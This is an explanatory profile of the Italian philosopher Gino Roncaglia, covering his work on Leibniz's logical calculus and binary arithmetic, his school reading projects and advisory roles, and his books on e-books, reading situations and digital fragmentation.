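# Gino Roncaglia: From the History of Logic to Digital Humanities and Artificial Intelligence

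## Who is Gino Roncaglia, and how did a historian of logic come to computing?

Gino Roncaglia is an Italian philosopher who began as a historian of logic and now works mainly on the digital humanities and the philosophy of information. He taught at the Università della Tuscia in Viterbo from 1996, and has taught at Roma Tre University in Rome since March 2020. Outside the universities, Italians are more likely to know him from the public broadcaster RAI, where he has been a writer, adviser and presenter since 1995, or from his books on the internet, e-books, schools and generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images after training on large collections of examples). Laterza, which publishes school textbooks as well as philosophy and history for general readers, published the best known of these books. In his January 2025 CV, Roncaglia counts more than 130 books and other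 publications, some of them co-written.

Digital humanities, in Italian *informatica umanistica*, is the use of computing to study, edit and transmit texts and other cultural material, and the study of how computing changes them. The field has had a place for people who read scholastic Latin from the start, because one of its founding projects concerned the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. In 1949 the Jesuit Roberto Busa approached IBM about using its machines to encode Aquinas's works, and by 1980 his *Index Thomisticus* covered 56 volumes of Aquinas and other Thomist authors. In a 2018 interview with ELR, an online review of electronic literature, Roncaglia called the project in a certain sense the first work of digital publishing.

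Roncaglia was a *ricercatore* from 1996 to 2015 and a *professore associato* until 2024, when he became a *professore ordinario*. These Italian ranks correspond roughly to assistant, associate and full professor. Italian academics also belong to an official disciplinary sector. On 1 September 2011, after nearly thirty years of using computers, he transferred from the history of philosophy to the sector for archives, bibliography and librarianship.

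### A logic degree with computers in it

Roncaglia studied philosophy at La Sapienza in Rome from 1978 to 1984 and wrote his thesis on the modal logic of the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). His co-supervisor, the logic professor Carlo Cellucci, had a strong interest at the time in logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers questions by deriving their consequences. For example, given that Socrates is a man and that every man is mortal, a program in PROLOG, the best-known such language, can derive that Socrates is mortal. This is a syllogism, a form of reasoning Roncaglia already knew from studying logic.

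Roncaglia told ELR that he took up programming for Cellucci's courses. He learned PROLOG, C and LISP. LISP, an older language for manipulating lists of symbols, was then widely used in AI research. The university had a Commodore PET. At home he had a Sinclair ZX81, then a Commodore 64, which replaced his typewriter, and later an Amiga 1000. In 1985–1986 he took a postgraduate diploma in computing for the humanities, also at La Sapienza.

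From 1983, a year before he graduated, until 1995, Roncaglia worked as a documentalist and librarian in the historical archive of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament. From 1990 he ran the project to automate and digitise the archive's inventories and documents. Readers use an archival inventory to find one paper among thousands of boxes, so moving it to a computer means deciding how to describe each item as well as typing or scanning it. In 1990 the President of the Republic made him a knight of the Order of Merit for his work at the archive.

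Roncaglia remained involved with parliaments after he left the post. In 2007 he and the philosopher Roberto Casati published a proposal for drafting bills with online collaborative writing tools, and in April 2024 he gave a keynote to the documentation services of Europe's parliaments on using AI in their work.

Roncaglia kept studying the history of logic. While still at the archive, he took a doctorate at the University of Florence (1989–1993), with a thesis on the logic of the German "second scholastic", the revival of medieval-style university philosophy in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Olschki, a Florentine publisher, released it in 1996 as *Palaestra Rationis* ("the gymnasium of reason"). According to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Gino Roncaglia*, a profile on a Swiss philosophy portal, the book's subtitle refers to discussions of the copula and of modality. The copula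 is the "is" in "man is an animal", and modality concerns words such as "necessarily" and "possibly". An old puzzle involving both is whether "necessarily" in "man is necessarily an animal" qualifies the "is" or the whole sentence.

Roncaglia started at Tuscia and co-wrote Laterza's first internet manual in the same year that *Palaestra Rationis* appeared, so there was no clear point at which he turned from a historian into a computing specialist. He kept publishing on post-medieval logic, including a 1995 paper on the Jesuit Smiglecius and "beings of reason", things that exist only in thought, and a 2003 paper on modal logic in Germany in the early 1600s.

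The longest is *Logic and Philosophy of Logic from Humanism to Kant* (Capozzi and Roncaglia, 2009), a survey he wrote with the historian of logic Mirella Capozzi for an Oxford University Press reference work. It starts with the humanists' attacks on scholastic logic and follows the subject through Descartes and the Port-Royal Logic, a famous French textbook. It then turns to the logicians who borrowed techniques from algebra, Leibniz first among them, and ends with Kant. Roncaglia wrote the first four of its eleven sections and the eighth.

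### Leibniz's numbers

Modal logic is the study of reasoning about what must be so, what can be so and what cannot. In one strand of Leibniz's thinking, as Jonathan Westphal summarises it, something is impossible if it is contradictory, or proves so on analysis, and possible if it is consistent. A truth is then necessary if its denial leads to a contradiction. On this definition, asking whether something is possible means looking for a contradiction, and one can imagine doing so by fixed rules.

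In a series of papers of April 1679, Leibniz tried to do logic by arithmetic. He gave each concept a *characteristic number* so that a reader could check by calculation whether a sentence was true. The number of a compound concept is the product of the numbers of its parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* quotes his example, in which "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, so "man", being a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every man is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. "Every animal is a man" would need 2 to be divisible by 6, and it isn't. The method relies on Leibniz's view that in a true sentence of this form the subject contains the predicate, as 6 contains 2 as a factor.

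The method fails for other kinds of sentence. Leibniz first supposed that "some A is B" is true whenever one of the two numbers divides the other. But neither 2 nor 3, the numbers for "animal" and "rational", divides the other, so the rule implies that no animal is rational, even though humans are rational animals. Nor can "no A is B" be inferred from the lack of a common factor, since 2 and 3 have none either. A single number can represent what a concept includes, but not what it excludes.

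Leibniz's repair was to give every concept two numbers, one positive and one negative, with no common divisor apart from 1. The signs work as labels: the positive number collects what the concept includes, the negative number what it excludes. Here is a small set, made up for illustration around Leibniz's 2, 3 and 6:

| Concept | Positive number | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | +2 | −5 |
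| Rational | +3 | −1 |
| Man | +6 | −5 |
| Stone | +5 | −3 |

The prime 5 stands for "lifeless", which the concept "stone" includes and "animal" excludes. "Every man is an animal" now takes two divisions, 6 by 2 and 5 by 5, and both leave no remainder. "No A is B" is true if the positive number of either concept shares a divisor greater than 1 with the negative number of the other. "No man is a stone" is true because stone's +5 and man's −5 share the divisor 5. "No animal is rational" is false because animal's +2 shares no such divisor with rational's −1, nor does rational's +3 with animal's −5. Its opposite, "some animal is rational", is therefore true, as it should be.

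For a concept to be possible, its own two numbers must have no common divisor. Multiplying the numbers for "man" by those for "stone" gives +30 and −15, which breaks this rule. A stone man would be both lifeless and not lifeless, so the concept contains a contradiction and is impossible by Leibniz's definition.

Roncaglia's first paper on Leibniz, *Modality in Leibniz' Essays on Logical Calculus of April 1679* (1988), is about this link. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, he aims to show how a numerical model of the modal concepts can be drawn from the April essays. He begins with the definition of modal terms through consistency and the problems in Leibniz's phrase "to contain, or imply, a contradiction". He then examines the numerical models, especially the one with pairs, which he uses to construct formal definitions.

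This is an ambitious reconstruction, given what the April papers were for. Leibniz seems to have hoped that humanity would one day find the "true" number of every concept and settle any question by calculation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in April 1679 he attempted something much smaller, a test of whether a syllogism is valid. An inference passes if every permitted choice of numbers that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true, so the test doesn't require knowing the true numbers. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz showed in 1951 that it accepts all the syllogisms commonly regarded as valid and no others. Leibniz never managed to extend it to negative concepts such as "non-man".

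The second paper, *Cum Deus Calculat* ("when God calculates"; Roncaglia, 1990), concerns Leibniz's view that God surveys all the possible worlds and creates the best. It first discusses what perfection means when applied to a whole world, and then investigates whether Leibniz's writings on logical calculus, mostly from 1677–1679, can clarify how God's calculation would work. For Leibniz, two things may each be free of contradiction and still be unable to exist in the same world, so the inhabitants of a possible world must also be *compossible*, his word for things that can exist together. The two papers publish the central sections of Roncaglia's degree thesis in English.

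### From characteristic numbers to binary code

Some three decades later, Roncaglia returned to the spring of 1679, this time for readers interested in computers. *Filosofia e rivoluzione digitale* ("Philosophy and the Digital Revolution") develops material from his chapter in a 2020 Laterza philosophy textbook, so the essay dates from that year or later. In it, he suggests considering 15 March 1679 as the origin of the digital revolution, which he says most people would place after the Second World War.

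On that day Leibniz wrote *De Progressione Dyadica*, four manuscript pages with the first systematic account of binary arithmetic. He explained how to write any number with the digits 0 and 1 and how to calculate with numbers written this way. He also imagined a binary calculating machine without gearwheels, in which an open hole would stand for 1 and a closed hole for 0. The first modern edition dates from 1966, and in 2003 two German researchers, Erwin Stein and Gerhard Weber, built a working model of the machine.

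Roncaglia reads these pages alongside the papers of the following month and finds that Leibniz turns concepts into numbers, then writes those numbers in 0s and 1s. In the example above, "man" becomes 6 and 6 becomes 110. Roncaglia reads this as one of the earliest and most radical expressions of a premise of the digital revolution, the power of binary code to represent anything at all. He calls this power "almost" representational omnipotence. His best supporting evidence is a medallion that Leibniz proposed in 1697 as an "image of creation", with a table of binary numbers at its centre. Leibniz also thought that the Chinese had anticipated him in the broken and unbroken lines of the *I Ching*, a comparison that Roncaglia finds somewhat forced.

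The connection between the two projects is largely Roncaglia's own. The manuscripts were written only weeks apart, but the essay cites no passage in which Leibniz writes a characteristic number in binary. Roncaglia says Leibniz had no direct influence on modern information theory, which he traces to Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, but he considers the conceptual link strong.

He also grants that nobody now represents concepts in binary in the sense Leibniz intended. This difference matters more than he suggests in the essay. A computer commonly stores the letter A as 65, and the factors of 65, 5 and 13, have nothing to do with the letter. In Leibniz's scheme, the factors held the meaning. Leibniz's ambition to put everything into numbers survives in modern machines, but very little of his method does.

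Computers operate on information as well as represent it, and to explain how, Roncaglia turns to the English inventor Charles Babbage. Babbage's analytical engine, which he designed in the nineteenth century but never built, had separate parts for memory and calculation and took its instructions from punched cards, an idea borrowed from the Jacquard loom. Ada Lovelace wrote programs for the machine, and Roncaglia considers it no exaggeration to call her the first programmer in history. (He mistakenly says that ENIAC was based on John von Neumann's architecture, which von Neumann described in 1945 for ENIAC's successor.) Roncaglia is as interested in the politics as in the engineering. Babbage asked the British government for money, arguing that better handling of information would help the empire grow and run efficiently. This leads Roncaglia to raise a question for philosophers about whether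 an information society remains under human government as it hands more of its organisation to machines.

The last part of the essay surveys hopes and fears about digital technology. The optimists include Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the mouse, who wanted computers to augment human faculties, and the French philosopher Pierre Lévy, who expected networks to produce a "collective intelligence". Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", began as an optimist but came to see the web as too commercial and too fragmented. The critics include Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who objects that large companies profit from what users contribute without crediting or paying them. Another critic is Casati, Roncaglia's 2007 co-author, who blames the design of smartphones and tablets for breaking up the protected time that reading needs.

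Roncaglia thinks it is hard to give a single clear answer on whether the pioneers' optimism was naive. He closes with the ethics of computing, singling out a distinction that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew in 1976. Machines can make decisions, which follow from data and algorithms. Choices also involve compassion, wisdom and values, and Weizenbaum reserved them for people. Roncaglia adds that the distinction matters especially for computer systems used in war.

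## What did he teach, direct and advise on at Tuscia and Roma Tre?

In his university posts Roncaglia has mostly worked on practical problems, such as how to run a course over the internet or how to interest a twelve-year-old in a novel. He was promoted slowly, spending nineteen years as a *ricercatore* at Tuscia, and moved to Roma Tre a week before Italy's first national lockdown. According to his *Curriculum vitae* of January 2023, he had held the national qualification for a full professorship since September 2018. This qualification only allows an academic to compete for a post, and his promotion took effect on 1 November 2024.

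### Teaching in Viterbo and Rome

Much of Roncaglia's teaching had moved to his new field before he officially changed discipline in 2011. He directed Tuscia's master's programme in e-learning, or teaching over the internet, from 2005 to 2014, and in 2010 he began directing postgraduate courses on e-books and on the semantic web. The semantic web is an attempt to add statements that programs can process to web pages, for example that Dante wrote the *Comedy* and that Dante was born in Florence. A program can then work out that a Florentine wrote the *Comedy*, much as a PROLOG program works out that Socrates is mortal. His other courses in Viterbo covered computing for the humanities, digital publishing and using multimedia to pass on knowledge.

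This work fit more naturally into archival and library studies, especially since he had worked in an archive for twelve years, and it would be hard to call any of it history of philosophy.

Roncaglia still works in philosophy. At Roma Tre he belongs to the department of philosophy, communication and performing arts, where he teaches the philosophy of information, digital humanities and digital publishing. In his 2023 CV, which he dated seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he named digital publishing and new forms of text as his main research interest. Two years later he named digital humanities and the philosophy of information instead, and added the philosophy of AI to his topics.

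At Tuscia, Roncaglia was the rector's delegate for e-learning from 2015 to 2018, then president of the centre that runs the university's libraries until 2019. From 2017 to 2019 he was also in charge of the e-learning course at the National School of Administration, which trains civil servants, and advised the school on its online system. When the pandemic closed Italy's schools, the publisher Mondadori Educational offered teachers free access to an introductory course on digital teaching for which he was the scientific lead, and more than 40,000 took it. Since 2023 he has coordinated the publishing and innovation strand of a national doctorate in cultural heritage run by the University of Rome Tor Vergata.

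Roncaglia is also a founding member of AIUCD, the Italian association for digital humanities and digital culture, and of Liber Liber, an association that runs Progetto Manuzio, a free online library.

### Augmented reading

Roncaglia uses *augmented reading* to mean reading a book, on paper or on screen, while using the network to find or add related material. In the interview *Between the Architect and the Oracle*, he recalls the publishing industry's early enthusiasm for "augmented books". He thinks people's reading habits changed more than publishers' products did. Readers now use their phones to look up an unfamiliar song or historical figure they come across in a novel.

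In the Living Book, a European project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019, pupils aged 9 to 15 made additions to books and attached them to the pages. Every item on the project's website, the Living Library, had its own QR code. A pupil could upload a video, print its code and stick it in the book, and the next reader could scan the code to watch the video. Roncaglia says that the team took a small printer to some schools to print the codes.

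In Tartu, Estonia, pupils worked on *Kevade* ("Spring"), a well-known Estonian novel by Oskar Luts. According to The Living Book's *Newsletter n. 9* (2019), they added a timeline of the author's life, an illustrated version of the most exciting episode and a quiz. None of these additions requires augmented reality, which overlays virtual images on a view of the physical world. But the project also used augmented-reality apps, so the two terms are easy to confuse.

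The project began as Roberta Morosillo's idea for the city of Vicenza, in response to discouraging figures on teenagers' reading. The EU wanted fewer than 15% of its 15-year-olds to be weak readers by 2020. Laino (2018) reports in *The Living Book* that the share fell from 19.5% in 2009 to 17.8% in 2012, then rose to 19.7% in 2015. The EU awarded €373,855 to nine partners in six countries, led by European University Cyprus. The Forum del Libro, an Italian association that promotes reading, was responsible for the teaching method. Roncaglia coordinated its team and led the group of four, including Laino, that wrote the guidelines for teachers.

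The method is less about gadgets than the printer and the apps suggest. Under it, schools should set aside quiet places and protected time for reading, an argument Laino takes partly from Casati, the critic of tablets. Teachers of every subject should take part, and pupils should use ordinary devices that any family can afford. Pupils should also choose the books, with the teacher's help and encouragement. The partner school in Cyprus seems to have applied this last rule loosely, since in the final year pupils in all its grades read *Around the World in Eighty Days* as an introduction to classic novels.

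It is hard to say whether any of this led children to read more or better. The main published evaluation is *Teacher Training for 'Augmented Reading'* by Meletiou-Mavrotheris, Carrilho and colleagues (2020). The project trained 141 teachers in Cyprus, Estonia, Portugal and Romania, more than half of them in Cyprus, but only 57 answered the survey after the seminars. Of these, 70% felt well or very well prepared to use the new technologies in class, and 91% had already tried at least one of the augmented-reality tools. They said that a shortage of computers, unreliable internet and an overfull curriculum might get in the way. All of them would recommend the training, but some would warn colleagues that it "entails huge work".

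Meletiou-Mavrotheris and colleagues also report answers from 100 pupils at the end of the project. On the website, 79% enjoyed exploring what other pupils had made and 74% enjoyed sharing their own material. Their attitudes to books were more mixed, as 59% said they read books because they like them, but 41% would rather play electronic games.

These last two figures are weak evidence of the project's effect without a comparison, such as the same pupils' answers at the start or answers from pupils who hadn't taken part. The article contains neither, and no reading-test scores. The evaluators had collected much more data, including classroom observations and surveys from before the project, but were still analysing part of it. Several of them also worked at the university that coordinated the project. Their results are decent evidence that the teachers who replied valued the training and that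 pupils enjoyed the website, but they don't show that anyone's reading improved.

The schools' own reports are mostly enthusiastic. The Romanian school reported that 200 pupils had learned to use the tools, and expected the effects to grow. The Estonian school was more candid, reporting that its teachers had hoped pupils would start thoughtful discussions on the website themselves but found that they mostly needed guidance. Pupils there called the site a "Facebook of Books" and asked for e-books on it, which copyright law ruled out. The project won a European Innovative Teaching Award in 2021.

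### Reading in twos and threes

Roncaglia saw two problems with traditional reading groups. In larger groups, children who were not used to reading tended to take little part, and pupils choosing their own book would struggle to find one that interested everybody. The follow-up project, ReadTwinning, therefore worked with groups of two or three. Roncaglia was its international coordinator from 2019 to 2022, again for the Forum del Libro.

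The pupils in a group share an interest but may come from different classes, schools or even countries. Each pupil answers a questionnaire about what they like. Roncaglia explains that recommendation algorithms can then go through thousands of answers and suggest partners, which makes the system a kind of "Tinder for education". The matched pupils then augment their reading with the methods of The Living Book.

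Roncaglia says these methods work much better in small groups. This is plausible, since a child can hardly stay at the margin of a group of two, but it rests on his own judgement. The Italian education ministry named ReadTwinning as an example of best practice. The summary in European University Cyprus' *ReadTwinning* gives the project's aims and dates but not how many schools or pupils took part, and the partners do not appear to have published an evaluation with those figures.

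The small groups fit his wider view of what schools lack. At the London Book Fair some years ago, he heard a comparison of the school systems with the best test results, among them Singapore, Canada, Estonia and some of the Nordic countries. They had little in common in how they were organised. Singapore, he says, had a single textbook for each subject and level, while the Nordic systems used none. But in all of them schools and teachers had high social standing, and pupils said they liked going to school, usually for reasons to do with their own interests. He concludes that schools should sometimes break up the fixed class and give pupils time and space to follow those interests. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since pupils may like school because they do well there.

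Grouping by interest also has a drawback, similar to one Roncaglia describes in the same interview. He fears that lessons AI tailors to each pupil could leave learners on remote islands with too little in common. Pupils matched only with people who share their enthusiasms might end up similarly isolated, although ReadTwinning at least gave them someone to talk to.

Since 2023, Roncaglia has coordinated Nereide, a project on reading funded by PRIN, the Italian scheme for research projects of national interest. In his 2025 CV, the name stands for "New Reading Environments in the Digital Ecosystem", but his profile for the Tor Vergata doctorate has "Experiences" instead of "Environments". Neither document includes any findings. He had previously led Tuscia's team in two other PRIN projects, one on network technologies for preserving memory (2006–2008) and one on repositories for sharing and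 reusing content (2008–2010).

### Advising ministries

In 2015–2016 Roncaglia was one of the consultants who helped the education ministry draft the National Digital School Plan, a programme for bringing digital technology into Italian schools. Action 24 of the plan funded school libraries to turn them into places where pupils learn to find and use digital information. From 2016 to 2018 he sat on the expert commission that assessed the Action 24 projects.

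Roncaglia's personal contribution to the plan is unknown, because he lists his roles without saying which ideas or passages were his. He may have influenced Action 24, since its aim is very close to his own interests. According to the Living Book project's newsletter, several participating schools in Vicenza used Action 24 funds, and their pupils made timelines, digital stories and book trailers, which are short films advertising a book.

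Ministries have continued to consult him about school libraries. In 2018 and 2019 he chaired the commissions that judged bids to form school library networks. Since 2022 he has belonged to the education ministry's steering group on school libraries, which also deals with training for the staff who run them. The group works under a 2020 law on the promotion of reading. Many ideas in The Living Book's guidelines, such as having a trained librarian on the staff and reading corners throughout the building, depend on such decisions about money and training.

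University libraries struggle with the price of academic journals. One response is open access, which makes research free for anyone to read online. Roncaglia was a member of the education ministry's working group on open access in 2018–2019, and he belonged to the equivalent group at the conference of Italian university rectors from its foundation.

In 2016–2017 he also sat on an education ministry commission that wrote guidelines for learning philosophy, his original subject, "in the knowledge society". He was one of Italy's experts for part of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, from 2013 to 2020, and a member of the culture ministry's committee on libraries and cultural institutes in 2015–2016. He also sits on the board of Biblioteche di Roma, Rome's public library network, according to a profile on the energy company Enel's website.

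## What do his books argue about the internet, e-books and reading?

Roncaglia's books are much better known than his committee work, and the first began as course handouts. In 1993 Marco Calvo and Pieralfonso Longo discussed Project Gutenberg, the American library of free electronic texts, on MC-Link, a dial-up bulletin board used mostly by people in Rome. Their discussion led to Progetto Manuzio, a similar Italian library named after the Venetian printer Aldo Manuzio. Its first texts came from Fabio Ciotti, who was working on a degree thesis with Giuseppe Gigliozzi, a pioneer of digital humanities in Italy.

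Roncaglia told ELR that at first he contributed only an idea, which was to publicise and fund the library by running courses on using the internet. He recalls that five of them discussed it in a bar in Rome's San Lorenzo district and decided at the same meeting to found Liber Liber, the association behind the library. The courses went well, and Laterza agreed to publish the handouts as *Internet '96*, which was something of a risk because the internet was then a subject for professionals. Roncaglia says the manual went through six editions and sold about 75,000 copies.

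Liber Liber also released free electronic editions of two of the manuals, *Frontiere di Rete* (Calvo, Ciotti and colleagues, 2001), which covered what was new online that year, and *Internet 2004* (Calvo, Ciotti and colleagues, 2003), while Laterza sold both in print. Roncaglia later argued that giving away part of a book often helps to sell it. The manuals are consistent with this but don't prove it, since nobody knows how many copies Laterza would have sold without the free editions.

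Roncaglia thought Progetto Manuzio would show what digital texts could do, and that universities and libraries would then replace it with larger projects. It was still active after twenty-five years. He credits Calvo's persistence, but also sees the project's survival as a sign of how slowly Italy has digitised its literature.

### Letters and pictures as numbers

*Il mondo digitale* (Ciotti and Roncaglia, 2000), "The Digital World", is a broader introduction than the manuals, which taught people to use the network. Its 510 pages cover computers and networks, electronic art, hypertext, virtual reality, AI, television and the politics of the digital revolution. It suited students of the humanities, whom both authors taught. In 2020–21, Roma Tre University still assigned the first nine chapters of the fourteenth edition for the first half of a course on digital humanities. That is a long time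 for a computing book to stay in use, but that half of the course covers subjects that have changed very little, such as the Turing machine and the basic design of a computer.

The course begins with digitisation, which means turning something into bits, or 0s and 1s. ASCII, a common code, assigns a number to each character, such as 78 for capital N and 111 for small o. In eight-digit binary, these numbers are 01001110 and 01101111, so a computer can store the word "No" as those sixteen bits in a row.

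A computer represents a picture as a grid of dots, called pixels, and gives each a number. In a grid three dots wide and three high, with 1 for black and 0 for white, a capital T is 111 in the top row and 010 in each of the other two. Colour takes more bits, commonly three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue.

Bits alone do not determine whether they represent a letter or a picture. The eight bits for N could also represent a dark grey dot in a black-and-white photograph. Lecture slides from the University of Bergamo make the same point about images, for which hardware makers and content producers have to agree on what the numbers mean.

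The choice of code affects what readers can do with the texts in a digital library. A photograph of a page of Dante stores dots, and a program can't search it for "Beatrice" until another program has recognised the letters. A text file stores the letters, so a reader can search it, enlarge the type or fit it to a smaller screen, all of which e-books depend on.

### Armchairs and desks

Roncaglia's best-known book on the subject is *La quarta rivoluzione* (2010), "The Fourth Revolution", subtitled "six lessons on the future of the book". The first revolution was the passage from speech to writing, the second the slow change from the scroll to the codex, which has pages, and the third Gutenberg's printing press. E-books, he suggested, might be the fourth. (Luciano Floridi's later book of the same Italian title is about something else, the effect of computing on how humans see themselves, after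 Copernicus, Darwin and Freud.)

The book opens with Umberto Eco's view that the printed book, like the spoon, is an invention nobody can improve. Roncaglia thought that this depended on what the reader was doing. A medium does not determine the text, he wrote, but opens up a space of possibilities with its own character. Meglioli (2021), in *Sfogliare o scrollare?*, sets out the four situations that Roncaglia distinguishes:

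- In *lean-forward* reading, the reader sits at a desk or computer and works on the text, underlining, taking notes or rewriting.
- In *lean-back* reading, the reader relaxes in an armchair or in bed and lets the text carry them along, as with a novel. Roncaglia compares it to watching a film.
- In secondary use, the text has only part of a person's attention. An audiobook during the housework is an example.
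- In mobile use, a person fills a familiar journey with a book, a video or music.

Lean-forward and lean-back reading overlap, and reading habits change over time. Roncaglia says people mostly leaned forward to read large medieval codices, studying a few texts closely and often reading them aloud. By the nineteenth century, books were cheaper and more plentiful, and much reading had become lean-back.

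He uses this to explain why early e-books failed to catch on. Without portable devices, people had to read them at a computer, which is tolerable for an article one is annotating but very uncomfortable for *Anna Karenina*. The question of whether screens are worse than paper is therefore too general. To compete with the printed novel, a new device has to work well in an armchair, not just at a desk.

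I think these chapters are mainly about the physical conditions of reading, such as the chair, the lamp and the battery, and Roncaglia's collection of old reading devices suggests he would not object to that description.

He also judged devices by what they allow the owner to do. Lorusso (2013), in *Quando il lettore diventa utente*, quotes his complaint about shops that sell devices which only accept e-books from the same shop. Roncaglia wrote that nobody would buy shelves from a carpenter who insisted on also being their only bookseller. Lorusso had bought the e-book from Amazon and had to type out the passage by hand because Amazon's software did not allow copying.

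### What happened to the fourth revolution

*La quarta rivoluzione* came out in the year of the first iPad, when rapid change looked likely. Roncaglia knew that such hopes had failed once before. *La cuarta revolución* (2012), the Spanish edition, has a section called "the lesson of a failure" about the first dedicated reading devices. He told ELR in 2018 that he had tried many of these devices, including the Rocketbook and the Cybook. The screens were poor, the batteries ran down quickly and the copy protection was "a nightmare".

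In his account, a real e-book market began only with the Kindle in 2007. Amazon's established position as a bookseller in the United States, together with its recommendations, reviews and discounts, mattered more than the device itself. Digital reading reached around 25% of the American market within a few years, then grew much more slowly. Self-published books took a growing share of digital reading, while the large publishers' digital share stayed level or fell.

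Italy lagged far behind. Only heavily discounted e-books sold reasonably well there. Roncaglia thought publishers had little interest in changing this because they depended on physical bookshops and saw e-books as a threat to them.

He had made a bolder forecast in *Crisi dell'editoria e diffusione del digitale* (2014), based on his evidence to a parliamentary committee. He predicted that digital reading would replace paper in most situations in the long run, though he gave no date. Most experts expected paper and digital books to coexist, and Roncaglia agreed only about the short and medium term. He thought digital reading would first need better technology, such as advanced colour electronic paper, and less cumbersome copy protection.

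Recent figures give little sign of such a replacement. Istat's *Libri e biblioteche* (2026), from the national statistics office, gives these shares of Italians aged six and over who had used each format in the previous year:

| Year | Paper books | E-books or online books | Audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 37.3% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| 2021 | 35.5% | 11.7% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 37.0% | 9.6% | 2.3% |
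| 2025 | 36.9% | 10.7% | 2.5% |

E-book reading peaked during the pandemic and has since slipped. In 2025, 71.5% of leisure readers used only paper and 10.2% only e-books or online books. According to Biondi, in *Books, a difficult 2025 that burned three million copies*, Italians spent €1,604.9 million on print, e-books and audiobooks that year, including €87 million on e-books, 2.4% more than the year before. The e-book share was therefore about 5.4%, compared with the 2–3% that Roncaglia gave in 2014, so it has grown very slowly.

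His medium-term forecast was right. The long-term one is hard to test because it has no date, but it looks less likely than it did in 2014.

His hopes for online discussion and shared recommendations have been less well borne out. In 2014 he noted that American e-book readers tended to buy more books than people who read only on paper, and suggested that these activities might be part of the reason. A simpler explanation is that keen readers were more likely to buy e-readers. Istat found that only 2.3% of Italians, and 5.2% of those aged 11 to 17, took part in such "social reading" in 2024.

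The reading situations were more useful for explaining what went wrong. Roncaglia argued that in the past, people with a varied media diet also read more, partly because they used different media at different times. Tablets and smartphones are comfortable to use in the armchair, in bed and on the train, so they compete with books in the places where people used to read them. Even if a device passes his test for lean-back reading, its owner may use it to watch videos instead.

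### Is digital content short by nature?

This competition worried Roncaglia because a book can hold a long argument or story whose parts depend on one another, while posts, messages and most web articles are short and stand alone. He accepted that people probably read more online than in books, and did not think this was necessarily bad. *L'età della frammentazione* ("The Age of Fragmentation"), which Laterza published in 2018 and in an enlarged edition in 2020, is about how schools should respond to fragmentation, his word for the dominance of short, separate pieces of content over long, structured ones.

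Roncaglia told ELR that he meant the book to be somewhat political and "militant". It argues against the idea that digital content is essentially fragmented, which he considers an unfounded myth. People who believe this may welcome fragmentation and fill lessons with short clips, or deplore it and keep computers out of the classroom. Roncaglia thinks both responses would be mistaken, because fragmentation belongs to a stage in the history of the medium.

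He compares the stages to early human history. The first users of the network were hunter-gatherers, who connected by modem, found a few pieces of information and carried them home to their own computers. The web brought farming and the first settlements, as people built sites that stayed in one place. Crafts and trade followed with social networks, as users produced and exchanged content on a large scale. The age of cathedrals, when people will build large and complex structures out of digital information, has not arrived yet.

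The analogy depends on a distinction between two kinds of complexity. A million short, linked posts have *horizontal* complexity, because there is a great deal to explore but each post is simple. A history of the French Revolution has *vertical* complexity if readers need chapter two to understand chapter nine. The web has plenty of horizontal complexity but, in Roncaglia's view, too little vertical complexity.

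Roncaglia is clearly right that digital content can be complex, since a long novel keeps its whole plot on a Kindle. It is less clear that the complex digital works he compares to cathedrals will be built. Villages don't always grow into cities, and the analogy doesn't explain why anyone would pay for such works. Roncaglia does not treat them as inevitable, so he gives schools a large role. He wants them to teach pupils to find, understand, evaluate and produce complex information. For example, a class might turn twenty web pages on the Revolution into one connected explanation of its causes, instead of making a slide for each page.

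Roncaglia uses textbooks as a test case for his thesis. Maria Elisa Bergamaschini, who reviewed the book for Il Sussidiario, quotes his view that a textbook should remain a "place of complexity", with room for argument, analysis and even narrative, and not shrink to a series of boxes and artificially self-contained modules. This is some of the best evidence for his thesis, because printed textbooks are fragmented in this way too, so the screen can't be the whole cause.

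Bergamaschini praises the book's orderly and rigorous structure and recommends it to teachers facing piecemeal reforms. She agrees with Roncaglia that textbooks are still indispensable, and considers schools' attempts to replace them with their own materials problematic, or even a failure, in rigour and coherence. She does not dispute his main thesis or ask how teachers would find time for the work he proposes.

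### Casati's objection

Roberto Casati had put a more sceptical case in *Contro il colonialismo digitale* ("Against Digital Colonialism"), which Laterza published in 2013. That October he restated it in *Contro il colonialismo digitale. Una risposta*, a reply to readers of the book. He opposes "digital colonialism", by which he means the ideology that any practice that can become digital must do so, but he does not oppose digital technology itself. He proposes a precautionary principle under which people should examine each change and negotiate it case by case.

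Casati thinks the change in photography succeeded. He argues that online voting should be resisted with all available force, because a relative or a mafia boss could watch the voter. Books and schools fall between these two cases, and their place there is disputed.

His main argument about books concerns attention. Advertising pays for much of the digital world, and it works by interrupting people and holding their attention briefly before the next message. Companies therefore compete for every idle moment, including those when a pupil might look out of the window. Casati suspected that time on digital devices was too broken up for sustained reading, though he admitted that this was an impression and that he was still looking for good data.

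Unimore's *La lett?ra rubata*, a review by Roberta Gallina, lists the advantages Casati sees in paper. A printed book is cut off from other media, its physical layout helps readers remember, and they can feel how much is left. Casati nevertheless expected the e-book to prevail, simply because it would come with the iPad as one app among many. Roncaglia made much the same forecast, but with some hope rather than Casati's regret. The Italian figures have so far borne out neither forecast.

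Casati also thinks the way people read affects how authors write. He calls the book a "technology of re-examination" because readers can go back and check an argument, and authors who know this take care over it. An author competing with banners and apps will instead try to surprise and move the reader, as a speaker does with a crowd.

Roncaglia had proposed devices with "reading times", during which they would block internet access. Casati doubted that this would achieve much. Books, readers and writers had adapted to one another over centuries, and he did not believe that a technical fix could restore that balance once it was lost.

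Roncaglia partly replies in his 2014 article. He says Casati's proposal for protected reading time and space in schools should certainly go ahead, but wants it to cover digital reading as well. For instance, he thinks school librarians should also teach pupils to search for and evaluate sources online. He does not answer the argument about how authors write.

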